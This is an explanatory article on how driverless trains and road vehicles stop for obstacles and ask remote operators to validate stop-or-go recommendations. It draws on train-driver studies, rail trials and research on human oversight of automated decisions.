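# How automated trains and road vehicles should present obstacle decisions for human validation

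## When an automated vehicle stops and asks a person

Automated trains and driverless road vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect obstacles, and they brake when the software finds something in the path. Often the object is harmless or moves away. Sometimes the software cannot determine whether the vehicle can continue, or is not allowed to make that decision, so the vehicle waits for a person to decide. That person is usually a remote operator, who monitors the vehicle, answers its requests or drives it from another location. The system may recommend staying stopped or moving, and the operator can accept or reject the recommendation. The operator's permission to move again is called a release.

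The protection this arrangement offers depends on whether the operator validates the recommendation before answering, which means checking it against evidence that could show it to be wrong. An operator who presses "go" only because it is the recommendation on the screen adds little besides delay.

### Grades and levels

Railways classify automation by Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA1 a driver drives by hand. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA, 2024) also includes automatic train protection, a separate system that brakes the train if it runs too fast or beyond the point it may reach, in its definition of this grade. At GoA2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver in the cab supervises. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of the upper grades. A GoA3 train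 needs no driver but carries an attendant for doors, emergencies and passengers' needs, and a GoA4 train runs with no staff on board.

The GoA scale classifies trains only by their staff on board, so a GoA4 train may have its own remote operator, share one with other trains, or have none.

For road vehicles the common scale is that of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its makers built it. If it meets trouble it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, without human help. The contrast with Level 3 matters here. A Level 3 car has a driver in the seat who must take over when the car asks, and the request is urgent. A Level 4 vehicle deals with the urgent part alone, and the question reaches a person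 afterwards. (Press reports about a train of the "fourth level" mean GoA4 and have nothing to do with SAE.)

Driverless metros have run at GoA4 for decades on lines closed off by tunnels, fences and often platform doors. Ordinary railways are more open. Gurnik and colleagues note that regional lines have no physical barrier around the track, frequent unprotected level crossings, and mixed freight and passenger traffic. They also point out that ETCS, the European train protection system, was not designed to detect obstacles. It can give a train valid permission to proceed over a crossing where a van is standing. At GoA2, the driver watches for such obstacles. Without a driver, a perception system has to detect them, perhaps with a remote operator as backup.

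### Monitoring, assisting, driving

The term "remote operator" covers three jobs that have little in common, though one person may do all of them in a shift. In monitoring, the person watches for trouble with vehicles that run by themselves. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or picks a manoeuvre while the vehicle controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person controls the brakes and power (and, on the road, the steering) over a radio link.

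Operators of automated road vehicles have used remote assistance for years. In Bryan, Texas, call-centre staff monitored a self-driving shuttle and authorised it to restart whenever it stopped for a pedestrian or an object. Nissan developed a version in which the operator draws a path around the obstacle for the car to follow.

This kind of job barely appears in the research literature on railways. *Teleoperation in Rail and Tram Systems* (Nick, Kluy and Deml, 2026) reviews 20 publications on the remote operation of trains that took the human side into account, selected from 505 screened after a search of five databases. Nine dealt mainly with remote driving and eight with supervision. None dealt with remote assistance in the sense of support for a decision without remote driving. The closest match was a cluster of "intervention and recovery" tasks, in which an operator answers a request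 from the automation, diagnoses the situation and drives for a short while. The review left out purely technical papers, so it may well have missed engineers' designs for a release button.

European project documents show a similar tendency. *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2025), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, describes a remote driver who takes full control of the train when the automation degrades and does jobs the automation cannot yet do, such as bringing a train from the depot to the station. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2025) sets out a Czech test programme in which monitoring and controlling are separate states, with one test for taking control of a monitored train and another for returning from controlling to monitoring. The programme also includes a "React to obstacle" test, but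 no separate test for approving a restart without taking the controls.

A remote driver must understand the scene well enough to drive the train through it. An operator who only answers a question can manage with less information, but may rely on the vehicle's own description of what is there, which is what needs checking.

### One event, from detection to restart

The line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov in Czechia is about 20 kilometres long and has several unprotected crossings. Gurnik and colleagues describe plans to test GoA3 and GoA4 functions there with a converted railcar. Suppose a van is standing on one of the crossings. The example that follows combines features of several published designs, which may not all appear in any single project.

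When the sensors detect an object, the software has to work out whether it is on the train's own track, on the next one, or beside the line. To do this, it needs a map and the train's accurate position. In AutomatedTrain, a German research project led by the infrastructure company DB InfraGO, the system compares detected objects with a digital map so that it does not mistake a fixed part of the railway for an obstacle. According to the project partners' handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a processing module then assesses the situation and decides whether to sound the horn, apply the brakes or inform the control centre.

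When a van is on the rails, the driving module in the Czech design brakes the train to a stop within ETCS limits. A Level 4 road vehicle would perform its minimal risk manoeuvre at this point, which might mean pulling over or stopping in its lane.

Once the vehicle has stopped, it sends a request to an operator. The request may be an alarm alone, a camera image with a question, or a recommendation such as "track clear, proceed?" If the vehicle reported a van, the operator then checks whether it was there at all, whether it has gone, and whether anyone got out and where they are now. Live video may answer some of these questions, and a call to the signaller or to someone at the scene may answer more.

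The operator then gives or refuses the release. The other safeguards still apply after a release. The train still needs permission to proceed from the signalling system, and Gurnik and colleagues specify that the driving module's commands stay within ETCS limits at all times. If the operator refuses, the next step is to look again in two minutes, send staff to the crossing, or have a remote driver take the train forward at low speed.

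The perception system keeps running when the train restarts. If it still reports a van where the operator sees an empty crossing, the train will brake again as soon as it moves, unless the operator's release also makes the system ignore that object. Ignoring the object lets the train proceed after a false alarm (a reported obstacle that is absent or harmless), but it also removes the last automatic protection at the one place where the system had reported danger.

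### How rail differs from road

A vehicle that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At round, illustrative rates of 7 metres per second squared for a car on a dry road and 0.8 for a passenger train, the car stops from 120 km/h in about 80 metres, while the train needs almost 700 metres and some 42 seconds. Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, and wet leaves or frost reduce the grip further. Freight is harder still, and Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) gives train dynamics, braking behaviour and older fleets as reasons why freight cannot simply copy the passenger plans.

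The same formula explains why many rail projects begin in depots, where trains move slowly. At 40 km/h the train in the example stops in under 80 metres, about the same distance as the car at 120 km/h, and a sensor can detect obstacles that far away without difficulty. Bosch Engineering, a partner in AutomatedTrain, offers its automation for low speeds first and extends it to higher speeds later.

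The operator of a road vehicle can approve a path past a fallen branch in the lane. A train cannot steer around the branch, so either someone must remove it or the operator must judge that the train can safely touch it.

People also routinely stand close to trains. They wait at platform edges and crossings, and track workers step aside for a passing train and then return to the track. The system therefore has to determine whether a person two metres from the rail is in the train's path or about to be. Cars pass close to people too, but at street speeds, and they can slow down late or move over.

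A train that stops on open track is fairly safe from a rear collision because signalling keeps the next train out of that section of line. A robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane has no such protection, and specialists disagree about whether stopping there should be called "minimal risk".

### Why the dangerous answer is "go"

A train at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second, so it covers a third of a kilometre while an operator takes ten seconds to open the picture and understand it. Distances and times are shorter on the road. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the impact. No remote operator can do anything useful in that time, so designers let the vehicle brake by itself and bring in a person once it has stopped.

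Stopping avoids the fatal error of carrying on and puts the vehicle in a safer state. A wrong decision to stay stopped then causes a delay of minutes. That delay has its own risks, since passengers on a stranded train may force the doors and climb down onto the track, and a car standing in its lane may be hit from behind. A wrong decision to go is still worse, because it drives the vehicle into whatever it had stopped for, with a person's approval. A recommendation to proceed therefore needs the most checking, and it is also the one everyone involved would like to hear.

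The scene also keeps changing while the vehicle waits. A crossing that was clear when the system made its request may have a child on it by the time the operator answers, and a forward-facing camera may not show someone who is now close beside the train.

This order of events has exceptions. A monitoring operator may notice something that the software has missed and stop the vehicle manually. Warnings can also come from the trackside well before the train arrives. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023) includes detecting people on the line beyond the range of the train's sensors, and a remote driver reacting to a fire on the embankment ahead. In such cases, the person may have time to decide while the train is still moving.

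A more serious limit is that operators cannot catch a real obstacle the system fails to report, however carefully they answer requests, because a miss triggers no stop and no request. Operators who only answer requests see the cases in which the software had low confidence, but not those in which it was confident and wrong.

### Tests and services in late 2026

Robotaxi fleets are almost the only place where remote assistance is routine. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions but leave the driving to the software. Zoox works similarly, with staff in support centres guiding cars that stay in automated mode. Passengers and other people on the street depend on the quality of those answers.

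Comparable work on open railways is still at the trial stage. In September 2026 the AutomatedTrain partners presented a Siemens Mireo, a regional train, that prepares itself for service, runs from its siding to the first platform and reacts to obstacles on the way. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* quotes a company executive as saying that the project proves fully automated driving feasible in open rail systems. But according to the partners' handbook, the train ran in a protected environment at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, at no more than 40 km/h and with a safety driver on board. A second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, ran on the public network with its obstacle detection in shadow mode, so the software recorded what it detected but had no influence on the train. Neither test showed a train reacting to obstacles on the public network, and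 official approval is still to come.

The Lastochka, an electric multiple unit, began trials at the fourth level of automation on the Moscow Central Circle in August 2026, according to Vedomosti's *На МЦК начали тестировать «Ласточку» с полностью беспилотным управлением* (2026). The magazine Profile reports that no driver is on the train during the trial. An operator in a control centre watches and can connect to brake, work the doors or raise and lower the current collector. Vedomosti, citing the developer, the railway research institute NIIAS, reports that one operator will be able to do this for up to four trains.

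NIIAS also reports that its system recognised signs and obstacles faster than several train drivers who took the same test. Neither outlet gives figures, and speed is less informative than accuracy, since a fast system can still raise false alarms or miss things. The Mireo is a counterexample to the institute's further claim that foreign driverless systems cannot stop automatically for obstacles.

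The Lastochka that has carried passengers on the same line since August 2024 has a driver in the cab, who supervises and works the doors. Russian sources call this level three, but in staffing it is closer to the European GoA2. www1.ru's *60 Fully Autonomous Lastochka Trains Planned for Launch* (2026) reports plans to equip 139 trains in this way between 2026 and 2029, followed by 60 fully driverless ones.

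Other projects test remote driving rather than remote judgement. Higgins (2026), in *Deutsche Bahn and Alstom complete first remote driven commuter train depot trial*, reports that the two companies drove a Munich S-Bahn train without passengers on a works track from a control centre, using extra cameras and a local 5G network. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes a demonstration in the Netherlands that combined a remote driver with GoA2 automation to park trains between services. Earlier European programmes had not tried this combination.

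The German project RemODtrAIn comes closest to combining a remote operator with automatic obstacle detection. It runs from October 2025 to September 2028. According to *RemODtrAIn*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) project page, the first trials are planned with an ICE 4 at the high-speed train depot in Cologne-Nippes, and later ones with a regional railcar at Annaberg-Buchholz. The partners also plan to try the obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation, according to Siemens' announcement, *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*. They have scheduled the vehicle tests for 2028.

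## What a stop-or-go recommendation claims

Suppose a regional train has stopped on open track at night, in rain. Its software has detected an object ahead and classified it as plastic sheeting, and the remote operator receives a recommendation to continue at walking pace. This one-line recommendation contains five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | What must be true of the sheeting | How this claim alone could be false |
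|---|---|---|
| Presence: something is there | A solid object lies ahead, and no second object lies unseen beside it | The wind has carried the sheeting away since the last clear camera image |
| Kind: it is plastic sheeting | It is loose plastic, with nothing heavy wrapped in it | It is wet cardboard, in the same place and just as harmless |
| Path: it is in the train's way, or will be | It lies on this track and will stay low as the train passes | It lies on the neighbouring track |
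| Harm: hitting it would do no damage | The train can roll over it without snagging a hose or throwing it into the overhead line | It breaks a lamp, a price worth paying to get stranded passengers to a station |
| Action: therefore go at walking pace | The train can stop within the distance its cameras cover, nobody is beside it, and waiting would gain little | A passenger has climbed down next to the third coach |

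Most of these conditions have nothing to do with recognising plastic. The claim about action does not follow from the other four, because the software may describe the sheeting perfectly and still have no information about the passenger beside the third coach.

Mistakes about an obstacle's kind also vary greatly in how much they matter. If the sheeting is really cardboard, the software has misclassified it, but the recommendation is still sound. If someone is sleeping under the sheeting, following the recommendation could kill them even though the software classified the sheeting correctly. Walking pace reduces that danger because at 5 km/h, with a passenger train's braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train stops in a little over a metre, plus 1.4 metres for every second before the brakes act. But the short stopping distance only helps if the operator or the software recognises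 the person before the wheels reach the sheeting.

Obstacle detection software typically attaches a class and a score to an object, such as "person, 97%". Even a reliable score supports only the claim that the object is a person, assuming that something is there. It doesn't indicate which track the person is on, where they are heading or whether the train should wait. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, give the example of a station platform, where a passenger waiting for a train and the rare person about to step off the edge belong to the same class, so a higher score would not help to distinguish them.

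The claim about what kind of object is ahead is less secure at night in rain. Müller and Schmidt cite research showing that image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, and may even label a cat with wrinkled skin an elephant. They add that classification gets worse in bad weather and that small objects and unfamiliar categories are hard to detect. Wet plastic, a raincoat and a sleeping bag may all shine in much the same way under a headlight, so a classifier could plausibly confuse them.

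### How train drivers judge a possible obstacle

Train drivers routinely judge path and harm. Müller and Schmidt, psychologists at TU Dresden, interviewed 33 drivers to learn what information they use, after a pilot study with six. The 33 were all men, with between 1 and 45 years in the job, averaging almost 20. Seventeen drove suburban and regional trains, ten drove freight and six drove long-distance services.

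Each driver looked at 15 still images taken from the train's point of view, in random order. The possible obstacles were people in eight images, objects in four, and both in three. The scenes included a crowded platform, a child with a parent beside the tracks, a track worker, five sheep, an abandoned pram and a fallen birch. For each image, the driver rated the danger from 1 to 10, explained the rating, said what would make the situation more or less dangerous, and rated how ambiguous it was. The researchers chose still images because drivers watching a video might take in movement without mentioning it, whereas with a photograph they have to say what they would need to know.

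The researchers then marked every statement relevant to risk, including statements about how the scene could have been different, and sorted them into categories they developed from the material. They found 11,741 such statements, about 24 per driver for each image. Years of experience made no difference to how many statements a driver made.

People accounted for 39.8% of the statements, and objects and animals for 18.5%. Most of the rest concerned context:

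- train operation, above all speed (13.6%);
- infrastructure, such as the type of line and the state of the track (9.9%);
- the environment, mostly light and visibility (7.4%);
- safety measures such as fences, barriers and signals (7.2%).

The consequences of a collision made up 3.4%.

When drivers talked about people, they referred most often to identity, meaning who was there and how many (9.6% of all statements). Mental states came next (7.1%) and covered whether the person could see or hear the train, knew it was coming, or intended to step onto the track. Location accounted for 6.9%, movement for 5.9%, action for 5.2% and physical features such as clothing and posture for 4.9%. Action differs from movement in that it involves interpretation, so walking towards the rails counts as movement and waiting for a train counts as action.

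For objects and animals, the drivers mentioned identity most often, in 7.8% of all statements. The two identity figures add up to about 17%, so more than four-fifths of the drivers' statements concerned something other than who or what the obstacle was. The exact share depends on the choice of images, as Müller and Schmidt stress, and more pictures of fallen trees would have raised it.

When the drivers discussed track workers, they talked about knowledge, such as whether the worker knew how the points were set, and rarely about emotions or intentions. With ordinary people, they talked about emotions and intentions, and rarely about knowledge. A safety vest was enough to make them talk about knowledge, even when the person wearing it was a photographer.

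### How the cues combine

Drivers seldom judged a cue by its appearance alone. Several expected a car standing on a level crossing to be gone by the time they arrived, so they worried instead about a second car approaching from some metres away. A small yellow object on top of a rail looked trivial, but drivers suggested that it might be a brake shoe, which could derail the train. One thought it might be a railway detonator, an explosive warning device, and inferred that a defective train was standing further along the track.

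The pram prompted the longest chains of inference. Nobody was visible in the picture, yet it drew more statements about people's intentions than any other image. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," one driver said, and he expected her to run to the pram even faster when she saw his locomotive coming. He was worried about a person whom no camera could have detected yet. The plastic sheeting might call for similar reasoning, since sheeting on a railway may have come from a building site or from somebody's shelter.

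Drivers also drew on knowledge that was not in the picture. Several said that they would know the history of a leaning tree on their own route, and would not worry if it had leaned towards the track for months. One driver expected people to cross the line in summer because he knew of a lake nearby. Another said that a lone person on a platform would be normal if a passenger train was due, and a possible suicide if not. Rain mattered because it keeps people from seeing or hearing a train and makes them hurry for shelter.

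The number of people in an image is a poor predictor of its danger rating. The crowded platform had the most people of any image and the lowest average rating, 1.9. The pram scored 8.0, about the same as a person walking between the rails towards the train (7.9) and the fallen birch (8.1). Müller and Schmidt use these ratings only for rough comparison, because a photograph does not show the train's speed and each driver had to assume one.

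Drivers gave more precise answers when asked what would change the danger. They said it would be lower if the train were slower, if the person were sitting down or looking towards the train, or if a worker raised a hand to show that he had noticed. It would be higher if it were dark, or if people were close to the rails, wearing headphones, facing away, swaying, or fooling about in a group. For the person alone on the platform, some drivers said more people would make the scene safer, because people do not usually kill themselves in groups.

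The drivers judged objects by both the likelihood and the severity of a collision, but they judged people almost entirely by likelihood. Müller and Schmidt suggest that drivers may find collisions with people too distressing to dwell on, or may have little to weigh up, because such a collision almost always kills the person and almost never harms the train. So the difficult claim about a person is whether they are in the train's path, including where they will be in half a minute, while the difficult claim about an object is more often how much harm a collision would do.

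### What an obstacle message has to contain

Müller and Schmidt addressed their findings to developers of obstacle detection rather than designers of operators' screens, but the findings carry over fairly directly. An operator who has to judge all five claims needs a message with more in it than an object class:

- Position relative to the rails and to nearby things, such as the platform line or the overhead wire. The drivers rarely mentioned how far an obstacle was from the train.
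- Movement over the last few seconds, its direction, and the time of the last clear view.
- For an object, its size, likely weight and stiffness, and what it could do to the train.
- For a person, what they are doing, which way they are facing, what they are wearing or carrying, and who is with them.
- The setting: crossing, station, yard or open line, whether a train is due to stop there, and whether there has been a storm.
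- The parts of the scene that the cameras cannot see.

A useful message about the plastic sheeting could read: "A flat object about two metres long lies across the left rail, 20 metres ahead. One edge has lifted in the wind. The middle is 30 centimetres high and has not moved. The cameras cannot see underneath." The label "plastic sheeting" omits the raised middle, which ought to make an operator hesitate.

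When the obstacle is a person, the message should describe what was observed and leave the inference to the operator. An operator can check "facing away, hood up" against a picture, but "unaware of the train" is a guess, and an operator who receives only that conclusion cannot tell what it is based on. The drivers themselves sometimes disagreed about what a cue meant, and some inferred suicidal intent from a hood worn in bright sunshine.

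The setting is the hardest item to supply. A driver in the cab knows much of it from memory, while a remote operator responsible for several lines may never have travelled on this one. Software can easily add the train's speed and the type of line, but Müller and Schmidt doubt that it can easily add that a hiking path runs nearby, or that people leave the path at a certain time of year to gather mushrooms. Some of this could come from maps, timetables and local drivers' notes, if someone collects them. If no one does, the operator has to judge the scene without this information and should know that it is missing.

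Designers also cannot replace the operator's judgement with a list of rules about which cues matter. Müller and Schmidt tried several such rules, including "closer is more dangerous" and "smaller is safer", and found counterexamples to each among their 15 images. The list above is therefore a minimum, and the operator also needs to see the scene.

### How well drivers detect obstacles

Developers and regulators need a standard for the software's own performance, and the obvious one is the driver it replaces. EU rules on risk assessment allow a developer to justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as that reference. They present 711 detections by qualified drivers in two train simulators, 424 from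 25 drivers at DLR and 287 from 18 drivers at TU Berlin. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, which paid for the measurements. DLR's web page for the project, *ATO-Sense*, also describes the purpose as a benchmark for the technical system that takes over the driver's tasks.

The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside a straight track. The cubes measured 90 or 180 centimetres and appeared when the train was about 800 metres away. The train travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. They drove either on sight or under one of two train protection systems, ETCS or the older German PZB. They knew that the train would not hit anything and that they did not need to brake.

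Tagiew and Balaji publish the data without average reaction times. The project's final report, *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025), gives these averages and includes 702 data points in its joint analysis. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow reactions, ranged from 1.2 seconds for a large orange cube at 160 km/h to 13.7 seconds for a small brown one at 40 km/h. Other things being equal, reactions to small cubes took a little over twice as long as reactions to large ones, and reactions to brown cubes took a quarter longer than reactions to orange ones.

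Drivers reacted more slowly at low speed. Milius and colleagues point out that an object grows more slowly in the driver's view when the train approaches slowly, and converting the reaction times into distances supports this. At every speed tested, the typical driver sounded the horn for the small brown cubes when the train was roughly 625 to 660 metres away. Braking at 0.8 m/s², a train needs about 480 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so the typical driver saw the cube in time. From 160 km/h it needs more than 1,200 metres, so no driver could have avoided hitting a cube that appeared 800 metres ahead.

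Outside the simulator, drivers detect obstacles much later. Tagiew and Balaji collect results from field experiments and accident statistics, including these:

| Object | Conditions | Typical distance at detection |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | Daylight | 400 m |
| Passenger car | Daylight | 300 m |
| Person | Daylight | 240 m |
| Person (with or without safety jacket) or car | Night | under 60 m |
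| Surface of 2 m², 30% contrast | Night | 180 m |
| Surface of up to 2 m², 8% contrast | Night | under 60 m |
| Tree | Japanese accident records, 50–70 km/h | 60 m |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident records, 20–120 km/h | 30 m |

The accident records probably exaggerate the problem, because a rock the driver saw in time is less likely to have caused an accident. But the very low night-time figures come from experiments. Even if the brakes act at once, a train can stop within 60 metres only if it is travelling at about 35 km/h or less. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric (2023)* similarly concludes that a driver can prevent a collision with a car standing on the line only in daylight, and only if the car's paint contrasts with its surroundings. The horn may still help when the brakes cannot, because people in the car can hear it from up to 350 metres away and may have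 time to get out.

Accident data support this. Tagiew and Balaji cite an estimate, based on records from an unnamed European region from January 2022 to January 2024, that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (margin of error 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions. A train whose software matched a human driver at night could still hit most obstacles on the track. In the plastic-sheeting example, the train has stopped for something that a driver at line speed might well have hit before recognising it.

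Another reason the simulator figures overstate drivers' performance is that drivers on the PZB route met eight cubes in roughly half an hour and knew to expect them. Milius and colleagues interviewed 17 of the participants, and about 80% said they encountered large objects on the line less than once a year.

The dataset is also incomplete as a pass mark because it covers only the speed of successful detections. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. The data also leave out false alarms. Drivers use the horn for ordinary reasons too, so Milius and colleagues discarded every press made while no cube was in view. For software, the false alarm rate is at least as important as detection speed, since the track is almost always empty and even a small rate per kilometre would stop trains frequently.

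The same cube looked about 70% larger on DLR's projection screen than on the Berlin monitor, and drivers in Berlin took 67 to 78% longer to react under comparable conditions. Milius and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the cube's apparent size. A remote operator looking for a dark shape in the rain on one tile of a video wall would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

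All of these measurements concern presence. A driver who sounds the horn at a brown cube has not judged what it is, whether it will move, or what hitting it would do. According to Tagiew and Balaji, specialists currently regard object detection and obstacle categorisation as the central functions for approval, which correspond to the claims about presence and kind. No comparable human benchmark yet exists for path or harm, which took up much of the drivers' attention in the Dresden interviews.

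### Whether drivers do what they describe

Experienced drivers recognise most situations at a glance, and the reasons they give an interviewer may be ones they thought of afterwards. Müller and Schmidt accept that their participants may have left out some cues they use and included others they have no time for at 120 km/h, or when they are tired or busy.

The counts can also mislead, because how often drivers mention something does not necessarily show how much it affects their decisions. A driver may mention where someone is standing only to identify the person, and may leave out the train's speed because it matters in every picture. When Milius and colleagues asked 17 drivers directly how they decide what to do, the drivers named the expected damage as their main consideration, although consequences made up only 3.4% of the statements in Dresden. The two groups did agree about people. The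 17 rated track workers as a lower risk than other people near the line (2.5 against 3.2 on a four-point scale). They said they first try to make eye contact with workers, but sound the horn and slow down or brake hard for others.

The objection matters less for designing an obstacle message than for a theory of driving, because the situation of a stopped train's operator is more like the interview than like driving. Participants spent an average of 54 minutes on 15 images, or about three and a half minutes on each, looking at a still scene and saying what they would want to know. An operator deciding about the sheeting may have a similar amount of time and a similar picture. It then matters more that a cue predicts what will happen than that drivers use it at speed.

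Müller and Schmidt cite accident research in which people's behaviour before a collision and their use of alcohol predicted collisions. But nobody has yet tested the accuracy of most of the inferences about mental states. This is another reason for the message to describe posture and movement and leave out intentions.

The simulator data cannot settle this question because they record real behaviour in a task that required no interpretation. Müller and Schmidt propose asking drivers to rate how relevant each cue is, but that would be another self-report. A better test would be to show operators recorded scenes with known outcomes, add or remove a single cue, such as the height of the sheeting in the middle, and count how often the operators wrongly send the train on.

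## What it takes to validate a recommendation

An operator can receive a complete obstacle message and still release the train without checking any of it. Suppose the screen reads "van gone, track clear, proceed?" One operator glances at a picture of an empty crossing and presses "go". Another notices that the picture is 40 seconds old, requests a new one, and looks for both the van and its driver before pressing "go". Usually both will be right, but only the second operator has validated the recommendation.

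Validation requires evidence that could expose a mistake. The first operator lacked this, because the picture would have looked the same if another car had driven onto the crossing in the last half minute. A practical test is to ask what the operator would have seen if the recommendation had been wrong. If they would have seen the same thing, they have not validated it, however long they looked at the screen.

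Approval is only the act of accepting a recommendation. A control centre can log the time and the operator's name, but the entry would look the same for both operators above.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues of risk or faulty behaviour and must notice those cues and tell them apart. Poorly designed screens and short display times can prevent this. Validation requires the same ability but, unlike monitoring, starts with a definite claim to judge. This narrows the search but also leads the operator to expect a particular result.

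Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it doesn't determine whether an operator checks a recommendation. An operator may trust the software and still check every release, or distrust it and let trains through unchecked at the end of a long shift. A good record justifies some general trust, but it doesn't show whether anyone is on a particular crossing now.

A good outcome does not prove that the operator validated the recommendation. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on a system appropriately. Reliance is appropriate by outcome if the person accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one, which nobody can know until afterwards. It is appropriate by strategy if the person accepted the recommendation when the system could be expected to do better than they would, and rejected it otherwise. Fok and Weld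 prefer to judge by strategy. Researchers usually measure over-reliance and under-reliance by outcome, which works well enough over many cases. For a single release, it is fairer to ask whether the operator looked at anything that could have changed the decision.

### The argument for a human check

Software makes mistakes, a person will catch them, and so the two together are safer than the software alone. This is the usual case for asking an operator, and it depends on four premises:

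1. The system asks when it may be wrong.
2. The operator has evidence that can contradict the system.
3. The operator has the time and attention to examine that evidence.
4. The operator may refuse.

All four have to hold in the same case. Plenty of time does not help an operator whose only picture is out of date.

The four premises overlap with a list from research on human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats the claim from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to being allowed to refuse, epistemic access to having the evidence, and self-control roughly to having time and attention. Fitting intentions are missing from the four premises and arguably belong there, since an operator whose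 bonus depends on punctuality may be able to find a mistake but have no reason to look for one. The oversight list describes only the overseer and leaves out whether the system asks, so an operator could meet all four requirements and never hear about the obstacle.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also points out the irony that developers build many of these systems to do better than human experts, then put the same imperfect humans in charge of overseeing them. The irony is weaker for a stopped train than for a moving one, because the operator has minutes to decide rather than the seconds a driver had. There are also documented cases of operators catching errors by automated systems.

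Staffing largely determines whether operators have the time and attention to validate a recommendation, and company rules determine whether they can refuse it in practice. The technical design determines whether the system requests validation and whether the operator has evidence that could contradict the recommendation.

### Whether the system asks

Engineers treat misses as the main danger, since a miss triggers no request. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) define the hazard for a GoA4 freight train as the detection function reporting "no obstacle" when there is one. Their detection module, designed for trains running at up to 120 km/h, has two channels that examine camera images separately, one with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel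 finds one, and it also raises an error flag if the two disagree for some time.

Disagreement between channels is an attractive trigger for a validation request because the software does not have to identify which channel is wrong. However, it cannot catch obstacles that both channels miss. Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a figure Gleirscher and colleagues use as an example. If the misses are independent, then out of 10,000 obstacles the channels will disagree on 768 and both will miss only 16. If both channels miss the same obstacles, they will miss 400 and never trigger a request.

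Alternatively, the system could request human help whenever a scene is unlike anything in its training data. The German project safe.trAIn studied how to assure obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, using a list of 22 concerns specific to AI. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the project could not demonstrate a solution for several of them. For example, handling rare and awkward cases requires reliably detecting scenes from outside the training data, and the project found no sufficient method. It did not address uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting when operating conditions have drifted from the training data, but the project had not yet applied them to its train. Some manufacturers may have gone further without publishing their work. Still, a developer who relies on the system to request help when it may be wrong needs a capability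 that safe.trAIn did not demonstrate.

A request can also draw the operator's attention to the wrong thing. In the plastic-sheeting example, the request directs attention to the harmless sheeting and away from the passenger beside the third coach.

An operator who responds to requests can correct wrong judgements about obstacles the system has detected, and may spot a nearby one the system missed. A safety case cannot rely on the operator to catch anything else, so the detection software must meet the required miss rate without the operator's help.

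### Evidence that can contradict the system

Operators often view the scene through the same cameras that the software uses. Glare, fog or a dirty lens then affects both, and neither has a view of what is behind a van. The operator's video may even show less detail than the software had, because compressing it for a radio link removes some.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this limit. Write *x* for the data the software used, *y* for its recommendation, and *z* for an explanation that the software computes from *x* and *y*. Let *R* be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

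*R*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *y*).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, because everything in it was already in the data and the recommendation. If the decision-maker has all of *x*, the recommendation adds nothing either. A box drawn around a dim shape may help a real operator find it, but processing the picture cannot show a person hidden by the van.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker has all the information the software had. If the software uses lidar as well as video but the operator sees only the video, the operator lacks part of *x*. Displaying the lidar points would give the operator new information.

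An operator who sees the same camera image as the software can still help, because two observers can read the same picture differently. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much useful information radiologists' reports and five image models each contained about patients whose condition was known from blood tests. Each model contained useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa, though the radiologists may have known more about the patients than the X-rays showed. An operator could similarly recognise a sleeping bag in an image that the software has classified as plastic.

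Showing a person only the system's answer may waste this advantage. Guo, Wu and colleagues also analysed judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or fake. The software's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

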